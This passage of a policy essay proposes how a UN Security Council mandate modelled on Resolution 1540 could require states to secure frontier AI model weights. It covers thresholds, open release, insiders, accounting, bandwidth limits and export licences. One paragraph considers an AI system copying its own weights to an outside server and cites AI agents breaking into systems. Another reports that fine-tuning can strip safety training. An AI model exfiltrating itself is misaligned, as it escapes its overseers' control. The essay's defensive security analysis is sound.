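One problem is that the footnote does not specify which state's list counts. If any state's list counted for everyone, the United States could have changed every other government's duties by amending its own regulations, and it is hard to imagine those governments agreeing to that. It is more natural to read each state's list as determining only that state's duties. But the Council only calls upon states to draw up lists, so a government that leaves weights off its list has no duties regarding them. A government that adds them, perhaps just to license exports, would also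 acquire a duty to guard them at home. The American control covered exports, re-exports and transfers, and probably nobody who wrote it thought they were taking on a UN obligation to secure servers in California. If this reading became widely accepted, it would give governments a reason not to list weights.

A threshold of 10^26 operations is also only loosely linked to weapons. It measures how much computation went into a model, and a model could exceed it while being useless to a bioterrorist. In the same rule that abolished the control, the Bureau listed the development of more effective weapons of mass destruction among the uses of advanced models. That supports the general claim that such models "could be used" for weapons, but holding a state to paragraph 3 would still require evidence about particular models.

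Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, rejects the reading altogether. She argues that states have never treated AI as within the scope of 1540 and that "related materials" has always meant things like precursors, toxins and specialised equipment. State practice is good evidence of what governments think they agreed to, so her first argument is strong. Her argument about meaning is weaker, because the definition expressly includes technology and a centrifuge design is no more tangible than a weight file. Nicolini also notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty states coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, does not regulate AI algorithms, and that the equivalent regime for missiles does not mention AI explicitly. The reading therefore has no support in multilateral arrangements and depends entirely on what individual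 governments choose to list.

### Proposals to extend 1540 to AI

In *New technologies and AI*, Nicolini and Punzi (2024) both want the Council to change the law, but they disagree about what it covers now. Punzi argues that an autonomous AI system built to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would already count as a "means of delivery", which the resolution's footnote defines as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed" for that purpose. Nicolini replies that AI improves delivery systems without being one. Punzi seems right about a complete drone built to spray a nerve agent, and Nicolini seems right about the software on its own. The dispute makes little difference to frontier models, because nobody designs them specially to deliver weapons.

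Punzi also thinks that 1540 seems to leave out dual-use AI (systems with both peaceful and harmful uses), since all its provisions refer to the specific purpose of proliferation. This goes too far, because the words "specially designed" appear only in the definition of means of delivery, while related materials need only be usable for a weapon. The preamble's warning that controls should not hamper peaceful cooperation in materials, equipment and technology would also be pointless if the resolution did not affect goods with peaceful uses.

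Punzi proposes broadening 1540 to explicitly cover AI's influence on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction, and adding guidelines on how to carry out the new provisions. Nicolini suggests that the Council could either amend 1540 or adopt a new resolution on emerging technologies. An amendment could add AI, autonomous systems, machine-learning algorithms and AI tools for cyberattack to the resolution's definitions, require reports on private AI development that bears on national security, and widen the remit of the 1540 Committee. It would rely on duties that states already understand, but Nicolini expects resistance from technologically advanced states and sees a risk of stretching 1540 beyond its purpose. A new resolution could set rules on AI-enabled weapons, dual-use software and access to cloud computing for training. It would fit the subject better but could take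 years to negotiate.

Neither author is mainly concerned with stolen weights. Nicolini's main example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that may have attacked people in Libya in 2020 without a human command, according to a UN panel whose conclusion others dispute. She leaves aside the help AI might give to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Definitions written for her purposes would be much too broad for a weight mandate. The term "machine-learning algorithms", for example, includes spam filters, and no government could make everyone who has one secure it.

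A separate resolution on weights alone looks better than an amendment to Resolution 1540. An amendment would reopen a text that took months to negotiate. It would also tie weights to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which would make it awkward to cover a model whose main danger is cyberattack.

### Compute, tests or a list

The simplest way to define a covered model is by the amount of computing used to train it, as the US control did and the European Union does. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties unless the developer can rebut the presumption (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). European Commission guidelines use a much lower figure, 10^23, as one sign that a model counts as general-purpose AI.

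A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, from the number of chips and the time they will run. Guards can therefore be in place when the first usable weights exist. The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Suppose that the amount needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. What takes 10^26 operations today will then take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year's time, and after two years:

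10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

By then a developer could reproduce every ability that had justified the line with a ninth of the computing, and the mandate would not apply. About five weeks later, a developer could reproduce them below the EU's line as well. Meanwhile the leading companies would probably be training larger models, so a fixed line would also cover more and more models that were no longer near the frontier. The Council could cut the line to a third of its level every year, but after six years it would stand at about 1.4 × 10^23, close to the Commission's mark for general-purpose models of any kind. The mandate would then cover a whole industry instead of the handful of companies it was meant for.

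Training compute is also a poor guide to whether a mandate should cover an altered copy. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues (2024) undid a model's safety training with ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, through OpenAI's own service for adapting its models. A thief who did the same to a stolen copy would add almost nothing to its total training compute. People can also compress models to run on home computers. The definition should therefore include modified and compressed copies of a covered model, however little compute the change took, as long as they keep the abilities that caused concern.

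Selecting models by their tested capabilities would better match the Council's likely concerns. A mandate could cover any model that gives a novice substantial help in producing a pathogen, or that finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended software. Such a rule would include dangerous models that were cheap to train without also covering harmless ones that were expensive. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report on open-weight models, recommends that government AI safety institutes develop risk thresholds and documented test methods.

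The report also illustrates why all developers would need to use the same tests. In 2025, Anthropic judged that its Opus 4 model carried a potentially high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, using tests and thresholds that the Centre describes as undisclosed. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of an updated model, R1, that scored higher than Opus 4 on aggregate benchmarks. As the Centre concedes, those benchmarks do not match Anthropic's risk measures, so the comparison does not prove that R1 was equally dangerous. It does suggest that a legal duty cannot depend on each company's own measures of risk.

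Test results also go out of date. Punzi records that in late 2023 OpenAI rated its models a low risk for help with weapons of mass destruction and a medium risk for cyberattacks. Less than three years later, the company put GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level for cyber. Someone would have to test each new model, and probably retest old ones when better tools made them more useful. Testers who do not try hard can miss an ability that a determined thief would find, and a developer who wants to avoid expensive security has a reason not to try hard. Tests also come late, because nobody can test a model until training has produced weights that a thief could steal.

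The Council could instead have an expert body keep a list. This would be closest to 1540, whose coverage is based on lists that specialists maintain. Nicolini describes the export-control arrangements behind some of those lists as voluntary groups that work by consensus and make regular updates. AI experts could weigh computing, test results and what was already public, and could drop models that no longer mattered. But consensus lets any participant block an entry, and yearly meetings would be slow for this technology. A public list that named unreleased models would also help thieves choose targets, so it would be better to list criteria than names.

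The larger problem is that if a group of experts could bind 193 states by adding a line to a list, the Council would have delegated a lawmaking power that several governments doubted it had. UN sanctions offer a partial precedent, since committees of Council members decide which people and companies go on sanctions lists. A similar committee could approve changes the experts recommend.

The best definition would probably combine all of these. A compute line would determine when the duty to guard begins, because everyone can know in advance which side of it a model will fall on. Tests would then exempt harmless models above the line and add dangerous ones below it. Experts would propose new figures and tests each year, and a committee of states would approve them. This is more complicated than a single number, but a single number would be wrong within two or three years. The definition should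 also depend as little as possible on labels. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout, as an executive order required. If a resolution's scope depended on such terms, states could keep arguing about what it covered.

### Weights that anyone can download

Even a mandate that defines frontier models well has limited benefit if another developer soon publishes an equally good model. The Centre for Future Generations cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, that open-weight models lagged behind the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch expected the gap to close rapidly. According to the Centre, later releases were mixed evidence, with DeepSeek closing the gap and Meta's Llama 4 falling short of expectations. The estimate is old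 for this field, so it is safer to consider the consequences of both a short lag and a long one than to rely on either figure.

Securing a closed model's weights delays a thief's access to its capabilities until a similar model can be downloaded. Suppose a thief steals a closed model three months after its release. If a similar model becomes downloadable five months after that release, the thief has a two-month head start. If the lag is 22 months, the head start is 19 months. Stealing the model before its release would put the thief further ahead. A mandate that prevented the theft would deny the thief only this head start, and two months would be a small benefit from the most expensive kind of security.

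Even a short lag may matter in some fields. If a closed model finds serious flaws in widely used software, companies can use a five-month lag to fix many of them before criminals have a comparable tool. Five months helps much less against a new pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer. The lag may also be different for a dangerous skill than for general tests. A thief can also publish the stolen weights, which would end the lag at once for everybody. Guarding closed weights is therefore worth somewhat more than the thief's own head start suggests.

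The US control exempted open models and any closed model weaker than the best open one. This is logical, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. But if a global mandate used the same rule, a single strong open release anywhere would free every developer with a weaker closed model from its duties under the mandate. One company could therefore narrow a mandate that nearly 200 governments had accepted.

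A mandate that closely copied Resolution 1540 could unintentionally ban the open release of covered models unless it included an exemption. The resolution requires states to prohibit unauthorised transfers of weapons and to control exports of related materials, and posting weights on the internet transfers them to every country at once. Drafters therefore need to decide deliberately whether to exempt open release.

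The case for exempting openly released models is that a ban would hurt countries that depend on them. Gomes points out that most countries cannot train or host frontier models. He cites Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), who found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI needs. China and the United States together had 49 regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. For a university or ministry elsewhere, downloading a model is often the only practical way to adapt one to local needs and run it without sending data abroad. Many of these countries would see a ban on open release as a way to protect China's and the United States' lead.

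A delay would be a milder restriction. The developer of a covered model would keep its weights private for a fixed period, while software companies, health agencies and others used the model to prepare. The delay would achieve little if nobody used it for that purpose. The Centre's report describes OpenAI voluntarily postponing an open-weight model in 2025 because of safety concerns. A compulsory delay would also make guarding closed weights more worthwhile. If the natural lag were five months and every publisher had to wait another six, preventing a theft would deny the thief up to eleven months in which to exploit the model.

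Licensing requires more of the publisher. The Centre argues for tiered openness, in which developers release weights only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. It is hard to decide what evidence would be enough. Gomes reports a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. An applicant could therefore not rely on the model's refusals and would have to show that the model lacked the dangerous ability, or that it added little to what people could already download. The Centre rightly warns that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far does not prove that open models are safe, but a regulator who treated this warning as a working rule might never grant a licence.

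Gomes mainly objects that restriction moves the risk elsewhere. If people cannot get capable models openly and have no supervised alternative, they will turn to offshore providers, smuggled chips and tools that nobody monitors. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, which the US Justice Department broke up. He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

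These examples show that people evade controls, but they are not very close to the case of unpublished weights, because a smuggler needs a chip that already exists and nobody can download a file that its developer never released. Users are more likely to switch from one publisher to another. If American developers stopped publishing their weights, users could turn to Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have mostly published theirs. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 despite severe American restrictions on chips. No national law can prevent this switching, but a Council mandate could in principle, because it would apply to publishers everywhere. The objection is therefore weaker against a global rule than against a national one, provided that China, which has a veto, agreed to the rule and enforced it.

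Gomes would prefer to build the safeguards into special chips that verify what they are running and limit unapproved work, so that weights could circulate widely under some supervision. He acknowledges difficulties with older chips, large-scale verification and civil liberties. The older chips matter most here, because a thief would use them to run stolen weights.

A first mandate should probably exempt weights that are already public. For a new model that crosses the capability line, it could require the developer to notify the national authority and wait a limited time before publishing the weights. Full licensing would require evidence that hardly anyone can yet supply. If states refused even a delay, and open models trailed closed ones by only a few months, the case for requiring very expensive security for closed models would be weak, at least as a way to keep dangerous abilities from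 criminals.

### Insiders, spies and a model that copies itself

Cloud companies can also hold a model's weights, because they rent out the computers on which others train and run models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, which created 4E091, warned them of a substantial risk that weights, being digital, would leave the country without the necessary licence if they helped to train a covered model for a customer based in most foreign countries. They were supposed to find out whether the customer meant to export the model. A weight mandate should likewise apply to anyone who knowingly stores or runs a covered model. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the duty by renting space from someone else.

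Resolution 1540 handles insiders well because its definition of a non-state actor depends on the activity, not the person's job. An engineer may be allowed to work with a model's weights but not to take them home. The definition needs one change, because an engineer at a private company gets permission from an employer, not a state. It should cover anyone who copies or transfers weights beyond what the lawful holder has allowed. The mandate would also have to make large transfers abroad subject to national export law, because a chief executive who sends the weights to a foreign partner has the company's approval by definition.

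State-backed hackers are harder to cover. An intelligence officer who steals weights on orders acts under the authority of a state, and that authority is presumably lawful under the state's own law. "Lawful" could arguably refer to international law instead, but lawyers disagree about how far international law restricts spying. A mandate that copied paragraph 2 could therefore miss the most capable thieves. This is another reason to base a mandate on paragraph 3, which applies regardless of who the thief is, and to treat the criminal ban as a supplement.

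Some hacking gangs work for a government that denies any connection to them. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as one not acting under a state's lawful authority. To claim that a gang had such authority, the government would have to admit ordering the theft, and most governments would rather let the gang count as a non-state actor. Any country that caught the hackers could then prosecute them, though their own country would be the least likely to do so. The government behind them would also be breaking any rule modelled on paragraph 1's ban on supporting non-state actors, although the support would be difficult to prove.

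An AI system that copied its own weights to an outside server would not fit the definition of a non-state actor. Drafters cannot dismiss this possibility after the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside systems. "Individual or entity" could perhaps stretch to software, but calling a program a non-state actor would serve no purpose, since no court can try it. The duties have to fall on people and companies. A mandate could define a loss of weights as any unauthorised copy outside the holder's control, whatever caused it, and require the holder to report it. A company that unknowingly hosted the copy would commit no offence, but once it found out, it would have to preserve the evidence and shut the copy down. Anyone who knowingly kept the copy running would be in the same position as a person who had received stolen weights from a human thief.

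## Writing the duties to account for and protect weights

Resolution 1540 has five short provisions on the laws states must pass: the ban in paragraph 2 and the four controls in paragraphs 3(a) to 3(d). A drafter would have to rewrite all five for weights, and some would achieve much less for files than they do for materials.

### Paragraph 2: the ban on taking and holding

No private person has a lawful use for a nuclear weapon, so a state can simply forbid anyone to have one. Chemicals are harder to regulate because many poisons have legitimate uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose, according to *Domestic Controls* (2024), an issue of a journal on Resolution 1540 from the UN's crime and justice research institute (UNICRI). The Biological Weapons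 Convention has a similar test for germs and toxins.

A thief's purpose would be a poor legal test in cases of stolen weights. The thief may only want to sell a model to a competitor but cannot control who copies it next. A prosecutor would also struggle to prove what anyone meant to do with such a general tool, while it is much easier to prove that the owner never gave permission.

> *Illustrative clause (author's own wording):* All States shall adopt and enforce laws that prohibit any person from knowingly copying, acquiring, possessing, running or transferring covered weights except as their lawful holder permits, and from attempting, assisting or financing these prohibited acts.

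The words on assistance may be the most useful. A thief needs expensive hardware to run a frontier model, and under this clause a company that knowingly rented him that hardware would also commit an offence.

A ban on possession is harder to enforce for model weights than for weapons materials. A police officer who finds nerve agent in a garage already has most of the evidence needed, but investigators who find an encrypted file on a rented server can't show what it contains until someone decrypts it. Investigators usually identify a file by its hash, a short code computed from its contents. Changing a single bit changes the hash, so a thief can defeat this check by retraining or compressing the model. Experts could still compare the altered model's weights or behavior with the original's, but a court would have to rely on their opinion.

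### Paragraph 3(a): accounting for something a thief leaves behind

*Enhancing Implementation of U.N. Security Council Resolution 1540*, a 2007 Stanford study by Weiner, Braun and colleagues, explains why nuclear material is worth tracking so closely. Terrorists are unlikely to have the resources to enrich uranium or separate plutonium from spent fuel, so they would have to obtain material that someone else had already prepared. Similarly, very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so everyone else would have to steal the weights.

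The usual way to keep track of plutonium is to measure what enters a plant, what leaves it and what remains, and to compare the result with the books. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. Suppose a plant handles 800 kg a year and the standard error of its yearly balance is 1% of that amount:

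800 kg × 1% = 8 kg

A plant that has lost nothing will then often show a discrepancy of several kilograms, and one that has lost 8 kg may show none. To limit false alarms at a plant to one year in twenty, inspectors would have to set the alarm at about 13 kg, and a theft of 8 kg would trigger it only about one time in four. A theft would have to reach about 26 kg for inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

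Balancing the material accounts every month helps detect a sudden theft, because the plant handles only 67 kg in that time and the measurement error shrinks to about 0.7 kg. It helps less against a thief who takes two-thirds of a kilogram each month, since a badly calibrated instrument can repeat the same error every time. Plants therefore add seals and cameras.

Nuclear material accounting can work despite measurement error because stolen plutonium is missing from the inventory. Copying a weight file leaves the original in place, so even a perfect inventory would not reveal the theft.

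Chemical and biological practice offers some alternatives. Companies declare their holdings of chemicals listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, and international inspectors check the declarations. Controls on common chemicals are much looser. According to UNICRI, weak monitoring by distributors has contributed to misuse in Indonesia, where buyers avoid notice by purchasing small quantities. The closest model for weights comes from biology, where measuring amounts is of little use because pathogens multiply. A careful laboratory instead records which vials it has, who opens the freezer and what leaves the building.

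A developer would need to keep a register of all copies of the weights, a log of every person and system that accesses them, and a record of data leaving the systems that hold them. The register can be long, because a popular model runs on many groups of servers at once and each group needs its own copy. It would let investigators recognise a secret copy once they found it, but would not reveal that one existed. Of the three, the record of outgoing data is most like weighing what leaves a plutonium plant.

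> *Illustrative clause (author's own wording):* All States shall require every holder of covered weights to register each copy, to log all access to it and all data leaving the systems that hold it, and to keep these records where the people with that access cannot alter them.

The last part matters because an insider with an administrator's powers could otherwise copy the weights and delete the evidence.

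Logs also have a kind of measurement error. If a company's systems access weights a million times a day and its software wrongly flags one access in 10,000, its security staff will have 100 false alarms to examine every day. They may then miss a real alarm, or raise the threshold so high that the software doesn't flag it. Outside inspectors at a nuclear plant can weigh plutonium on their own scales, but for model weights they mostly have to trust records that the company's own machines produced.

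### How a limit on outgoing data buys time

A monthly check would be far too slow for weights. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A connection of one gigabit per second, which many offices have, moves it in:

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^9 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

If the only way out is a connection of 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days.

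A slow connection gives defenders time to react, but it does not stop the theft by itself. With nobody watching, it could carry 39 copies of the model in a year. Suppose a company needs 12 hours to notice an unusual transfer and cut the connection. At the higher speed, the thief would have finished almost ten hours earlier. At the lower speed, he would have 54 gigabytes, about 5% of the file. That is worth much less than 5% of the model, because a model runs its calculations through all its layers in turn and won't work with most of them missing.

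The thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. The usual method is to round each number so that it takes up less space, which costs some quality but often surprisingly little. Times fall in proportion to the size:

| Storage per parameter | Size of a one-trillion-parameter model | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| 1 byte | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
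| Half a byte | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |

A company that stores its model at two bytes per parameter might think it has more than 18 days to catch a thief, when a thief who compresses the weights could finish sending them in fewer than five. A rule on outgoing data should therefore be based on the smallest version of the model that would still be dangerous. Compression also gives defenders another chance to catch the thief, because it has to be done inside the company's network before the weights are sent, and a large unexplained computing job should stand out in the logs.

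The limit on outgoing data must be high enough to let customers receive their answers. For example, a data centre that produces 100,000 tokens of text a second, at about four bytes each, sends out 3.2 megabits a second, or a terabyte in 29 days. A thief who could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers could therefore steal them slowly without exceeding the limit. Images and video take up far more space than text, so a service that produces them would need a higher limit or a separate connection.

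*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that set out the five security levels, recommends physical limits on the bandwidth between devices that hold weights and the outside world. The limits need to be physical because an intruder who has taken over the network could switch off a limit that existed only in software. Bandwidth limits will not stop an employee from walking out with a drive, so that risk is a matter for physical protection.

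### Paragraph 3(b): guards, walls and encryption

UNICRI gives examples of what governments have done to meet the resolution's one-line duty of physical protection. Kenya's nuclear regulator requires several layers of access control, continuous surveillance and background checks, and material travels by road with GPS tracking and an armed escort. After the September 2001 attacks, Japan's police began stationing anti-firearms squads at nuclear plants, and its Coast Guard started continuous armed patrols offshore. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the Japanese government made plant operators widen their restricted zones and check the reliability of their staff.

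Chemical plants often get much less protection. The United States has about 100,000 sites with dangerous chemicals, according to the federal agency responsible for securing them. Through its voluntary ChemLock programme, the agency asks companies whether they can detect an attack, delay the attacker and respond in time, and offers free visits from experts. The agency's mandatory scheme for high-risk sites had lapsed by the time UNICRI's journal came out. The experts had made a little over 220 visits since 2021, about one for every 450 sites. The same wording in the resolution can therefore lead to armed patrols for one material and only free advice for another.

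Detection, delay and response also apply to weights. Just as a fence is useful if it delays an intruder until guards arrive, a limit on outgoing data is useful if it slows the theft of weights enough for defenders to stop it. But most attacks on weights would come over the network, so the equivalent of physical protection has to be largely digital.

Encryption makes some of this easier for weights than for plutonium. A company can send encrypted weights between data centres without an armed escort if it sends the key separately. But servers must decrypt the weights to run the model. Nevo and colleagues recommend confidential computing, in which the chip decrypts data only inside a protected area. They found strong agreement in the industry that this was worth doing, but thought it harder than their other urgent measures, which included keeping weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the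 number of people with access, watching for insiders and hiring outside experts to attempt a break-in. In 2024 they judged that most of these steps would take about a year and that frontier companies had not yet fully carried them out.

> *Illustrative clause (author's own wording):* All States shall require every holder of covered weights to keep them only on access-controlled systems and encrypt them in storage and in transit; to vet everyone who can access them; to prevent the removal of storage devices; and to physically limit how fast data can leave.

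A clause on protecting weights should cover more than the walls and guards that "physical protection" usually suggests, because those would not prevent most of the ways to steal a file. Japan's example suggests that companies should not have to do everything themselves. Nuclear plant operators there fence the plants and check their staff, but they do not have to fight off armed attackers alone. A developer facing a foreign intelligence service similarly needs help that only a government can give, such as secret information about the service's methods.

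### Paragraphs 3(c) and 3(d): borders and exports

Border control is the duty that adapts least well to weights. Plutonium gives off radiation, and Kenya, for example, has put detectors at key entry points and trained its customs officers to deal with nuclear material. Chemicals and pathogens are harder to detect, but they still have to cross the border in a container with some sort of paperwork. Weights can cross it as encrypted traffic that looks like any other. Even when someone carries them on a drive, a customs officer has no reason to pick that drive out. A government could try to search everyone's traffic and devices, but this would be hugely intrusive and unlikely to find anything.

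The law enforcement half of paragraph 3(c) applies better to weights. Someone may try to sell stolen weights, possibly through brokers, who were central to the Khan network. Police can investigate such sales, but they need to hear about the theft quickly, and a company may not report it for fear of harming its reputation. States already report thefts and losses of nuclear material to an IAEA database, and a confidential equivalent for weights would help governments notice when one gang is attacking several developers.

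> *Illustrative clause (author's own wording):* All States shall require holders to report any unauthorised copy of covered weights within 24 hours of discovering it, shall empower their authorities to order anyone hosting the copy to preserve evidence and stop running it, and shall help other States to trace it.

Paragraph 3(d) deals with exports made openly. A company that wants to ship a controlled pump abroad applies for a licence, and officials check who will use it and for what. Developers also export weights openly when they install copies in foreign data centres to serve customers there, and they may share copies with foreign partners. The licensing authority could check the security of the site that will receive the copy.

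Drafters would have to define "export" carefully. A customer in another country who asks a model questions never receives its weights, so ordinary use should not need a licence. An engineer abroad who can log in and download the weights should count as receiving them, even if he hasn't downloaded them yet. The resolution's duty to control transit makes little sense for weights, since an encrypted file sent from Dublin to Singapore may pass through networks in several countries whose operators cannot tell what it is.

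> *Illustrative clause (author's own wording):* All States shall require a licence to send covered weights to another State or to give anyone there the means to copy them. They shall grant the licence only if the recipient will protect the weights to the same standard and will not pass them on. This clause does not apply to weights that their developer has lawfully published.

A licence for a pump can require the buyer to allow inspections, and an inspector can check that the pump is still there. With weights, the inspector can check that a copy is still there, but can't fully verify that no other copies exist or that the recipient has deleted the file when the licence ends. The authority therefore has to be stricter about whom it trusts at the start. Requiring a separate licence for every new server hall would slow companies down, so it would be sensible to approve a site once and let a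 developer move later models there.

### Who decides what is "appropriate effective"

Each government decides for itself what "appropriate effective" means. International Peace Institute (2012), a study of the 1540 Committee and its experts, notes that the Committee does not create specific standards. The Committee said in a report to the UN Security Council (2011) that measures should be "appropriate and effective to their national circumstances".

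"Effective" and "appropriate" can require different things. "Effective" suggests a result, such as preventing the theft of plutonium, while "appropriate" lets a government take into account its budget and how much it has to protect. A poor country may reasonably do less than a rich one, but the results have been uneven. The Stimson Center's *Integrated Implementation of Strategic Trade Control Regimes* (2022) quotes the Committee's 2016 review, which found some progress on accounting, security and export controls but thought many states still had significant work to do. The vague wording may partly explain this, but some of those states also lacked money and trained staff.

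Adjusting the duty to national circumstances makes more sense for nuclear material than for weights. The IAEA's recommendations on physical protection put two kilograms or more of fresh plutonium in the top category and smaller amounts in lower ones, so a laboratory with a few grams needs much less security than a reprocessing plant. A country with little material can therefore reasonably do little. But every complete copy of a model's weights is equally valuable to a thief. If a developer keeps 1,000 copies in well-guarded American data centres and one in a small country with weak security, a thief will target the copy in the small country. The standard for appropriate security should therefore depend on what the model can do, not on how many copies a country holds or how rich it is.

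### The texts behind Resolution 1540

The Council could leave the details open because governments had other texts to consult. The resolution's preamble mentions the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, and the IAEA had published detailed recommendations, INFCIRC/225, that covered measures such as access control and guards. But in 2004 most of the convention's protection duties covered only material in international transport, and an amendment extending them to domestic use and storage did not take effect until 2016. INFCIRC/225 covered domestic sites, but only as a recommendation.

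The Chemical Weapons Convention contained schedules, declarations and inspections, which are mainly ways to account for chemicals. Betancourt and Khoshabi, two officials of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, write in UNICRI's journal that there is no broadly applicable guidance on keeping chemicals secure, so countries have protected them in fragmented and inconsistent ways. If they are right, the convention supplied only about half of the detail that the Council left out, mainly the part on accounting.

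The resolution had even less to build on for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors or agency of its own, so the saving clause in paragraph 5 names a responsible agency for nuclear and chemical matters but not for biological ones. A short guide to further reading on paragraph 3(a), in the same issue of the journal, lists an IAEA handbook for nuclear accounting and a US government fact sheet for storing biological materials.

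The Council has since tried to supply more detail by encouraging the 1540 Committee, in Resolution 2663 (2022), to prepare voluntary technical guides. At an open meeting in October 2024, twenty years after the original resolution, Ecuador, France and the United States were still asking for the guides to be finished quickly. A mandate on weights that left the detail for later could easily lead to a similar delay, and AI could change a great deal in that time.

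### What could hold the detail for weights

RAND's five security levels are the obvious candidate for a standard, because developers and governments already use them to discuss security. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop, which suits a mandate concerned with particular kinds of thief, but RAND did not intend the levels as a standard. China and Russia, which can veto Security Council resolutions, would also probably object to writing one American research organisation's scale into international law.

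The European Union has a text closer to what a regulator needs. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer first sets a security goal by naming the attackers it means to resist, who must include insiders and non-state outsiders. It then adopts the listed measures or alternatives that achieve the same aims. For unreleased weights, the measures include keeping a register of everywhere the company stores them, encrypting them, hardening interfaces and protecting against insiders. The company must also have outside reviewers assess its security.

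The register is almost exactly what a counterpart to paragraph 3(a) would require. The code's security goal would be the weak point in a global mandate, because a developer has to plan for spies only if it counts them among the attackers it expects. Two companies with similar models could therefore aim at quite different levels of security. The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights the public can download, the same loophole that the American export control had. The code is still a good source of wording, but countries outside Europe would want a say in it before accepting it as their own standard.

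A new international standard would give them one. A body such as the International Organization for Standardization could draw on both texts and add tests for checking compliance. But *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to regulate frontier AI, warns that standards can be slow to update when many parties have to agree, and that industry may dominate the bodies that write them. An industry-led standard could also end up describing what the leading companies already do.

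The Council need not wait for an international standard. A mandate could begin with a short annex listing measures that appear in both the RAND report and the EU code, such as a register of copies, encryption and an insider programme. The standard could replace the annex once it was ready. Some of the detail should stay out of public documents. INFCIRC/225 is public, but governments generally keep secret their assessment of the attackers that a nuclear plant must be ready to face. A standard for weights could likewise be public while the assessments of attackers stay secret.

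### A fixed level or an open standard

A fixed rule specifies what a company must do, such as meet a numbered level by a certain date, while an open standard specifies only what the company must achieve. Schuett and colleagues find that fixed rules are cheaper to enforce and give companies more certainty, but go out of date and encourage companies to follow the wording of a rule rather than its purpose. Open standards adapt better but make more work for the regulator. Schuett and colleagues place weight security around the middle of the range between the two. The right controls depend heavily on how a company has built its systems, but national security agencies know enough about serious attackers to write fairly specific guidance.

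Schuett and colleagues also describe a change in American nuclear regulation. The regulator originally gave power plants detailed rules to prevent a reactor meltdown. These did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and companies found them burdensome, so from the 1990s the regulator moved towards broader principles. Those rules were about safety, not theft, but they add that nuclear regulators began with more expertise than the industry they supervised, which is certainly not true of AI. If even nuclear regulators chose inadequate measures, the Security Council is unlikely to choose the right ones for a technology that changes every few months.

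An open standard needs a regulator who can judge whether a company's measures are good enough, and many governments have no one who can. Schuett and colleagues recommend close oversight along with the principles, so a country that adopted the principles alone would be relying on little more than a company's promise. A fixed list is more realistic for countries without a capable regulator, because an official who cannot assess a company's defences as a whole can still check whether it keeps a register and has had an outside test.

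Cost matters for both approaches. The cost of the highest security levels is hard to estimate because some of the equipment did not exist when RAND described them. They would also slow research, because researchers work more slowly when their systems are cut off from the internet. A company that accepted this alone might fall behind its rivals, and a rule for everyone would remove that disadvantage. But a fixed and expensive level would burden smaller developers most, and countries hoping to build an AI industry would suspect the leading countries of shutting them out. If companies choose their own level, those that consider only their own losses will spend too little, because most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people.

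The duty to protect weights is hardest to write for attacks by states. About a dozen of the 38 kinds of attack that RAND listed are probably beyond criminals and terrorists but within reach of governments. Nevo and colleagues thought in 2024 that it might take around five years to develop the measures needed to protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. If the Council required this protection now, companies would have to take their best models offline or break the law, and governments would most likely ignore the rule. But if it only ever required protection from criminals, weights would stay exposed to foreign intelligence services.

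A workable text would treat state attackers separately from other attackers. It could require immediate protection against criminal groups, terrorists and insiders, and define that duty by the attackers to be stopped rather than by a list of equipment. The duty would then become more demanding as AI gave criminals better tools, without a new vote. Outside estimates put the leading companies at about this level already, so the rule would mainly affect developers who lag behind and data centres that hold copies of weights for others. For state attackers, the text could phase in requirements, such as physical limits on outgoing data within two years, and isolated networks for the most dangerous models once experts judge such networks practical.

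> *Illustrative clause (author's own wording):* Measures are appropriate and effective only if, within the past year, independent testers using the methods of well-resourced criminal groups and of insiders have tried and failed to obtain a usable copy of the weights.

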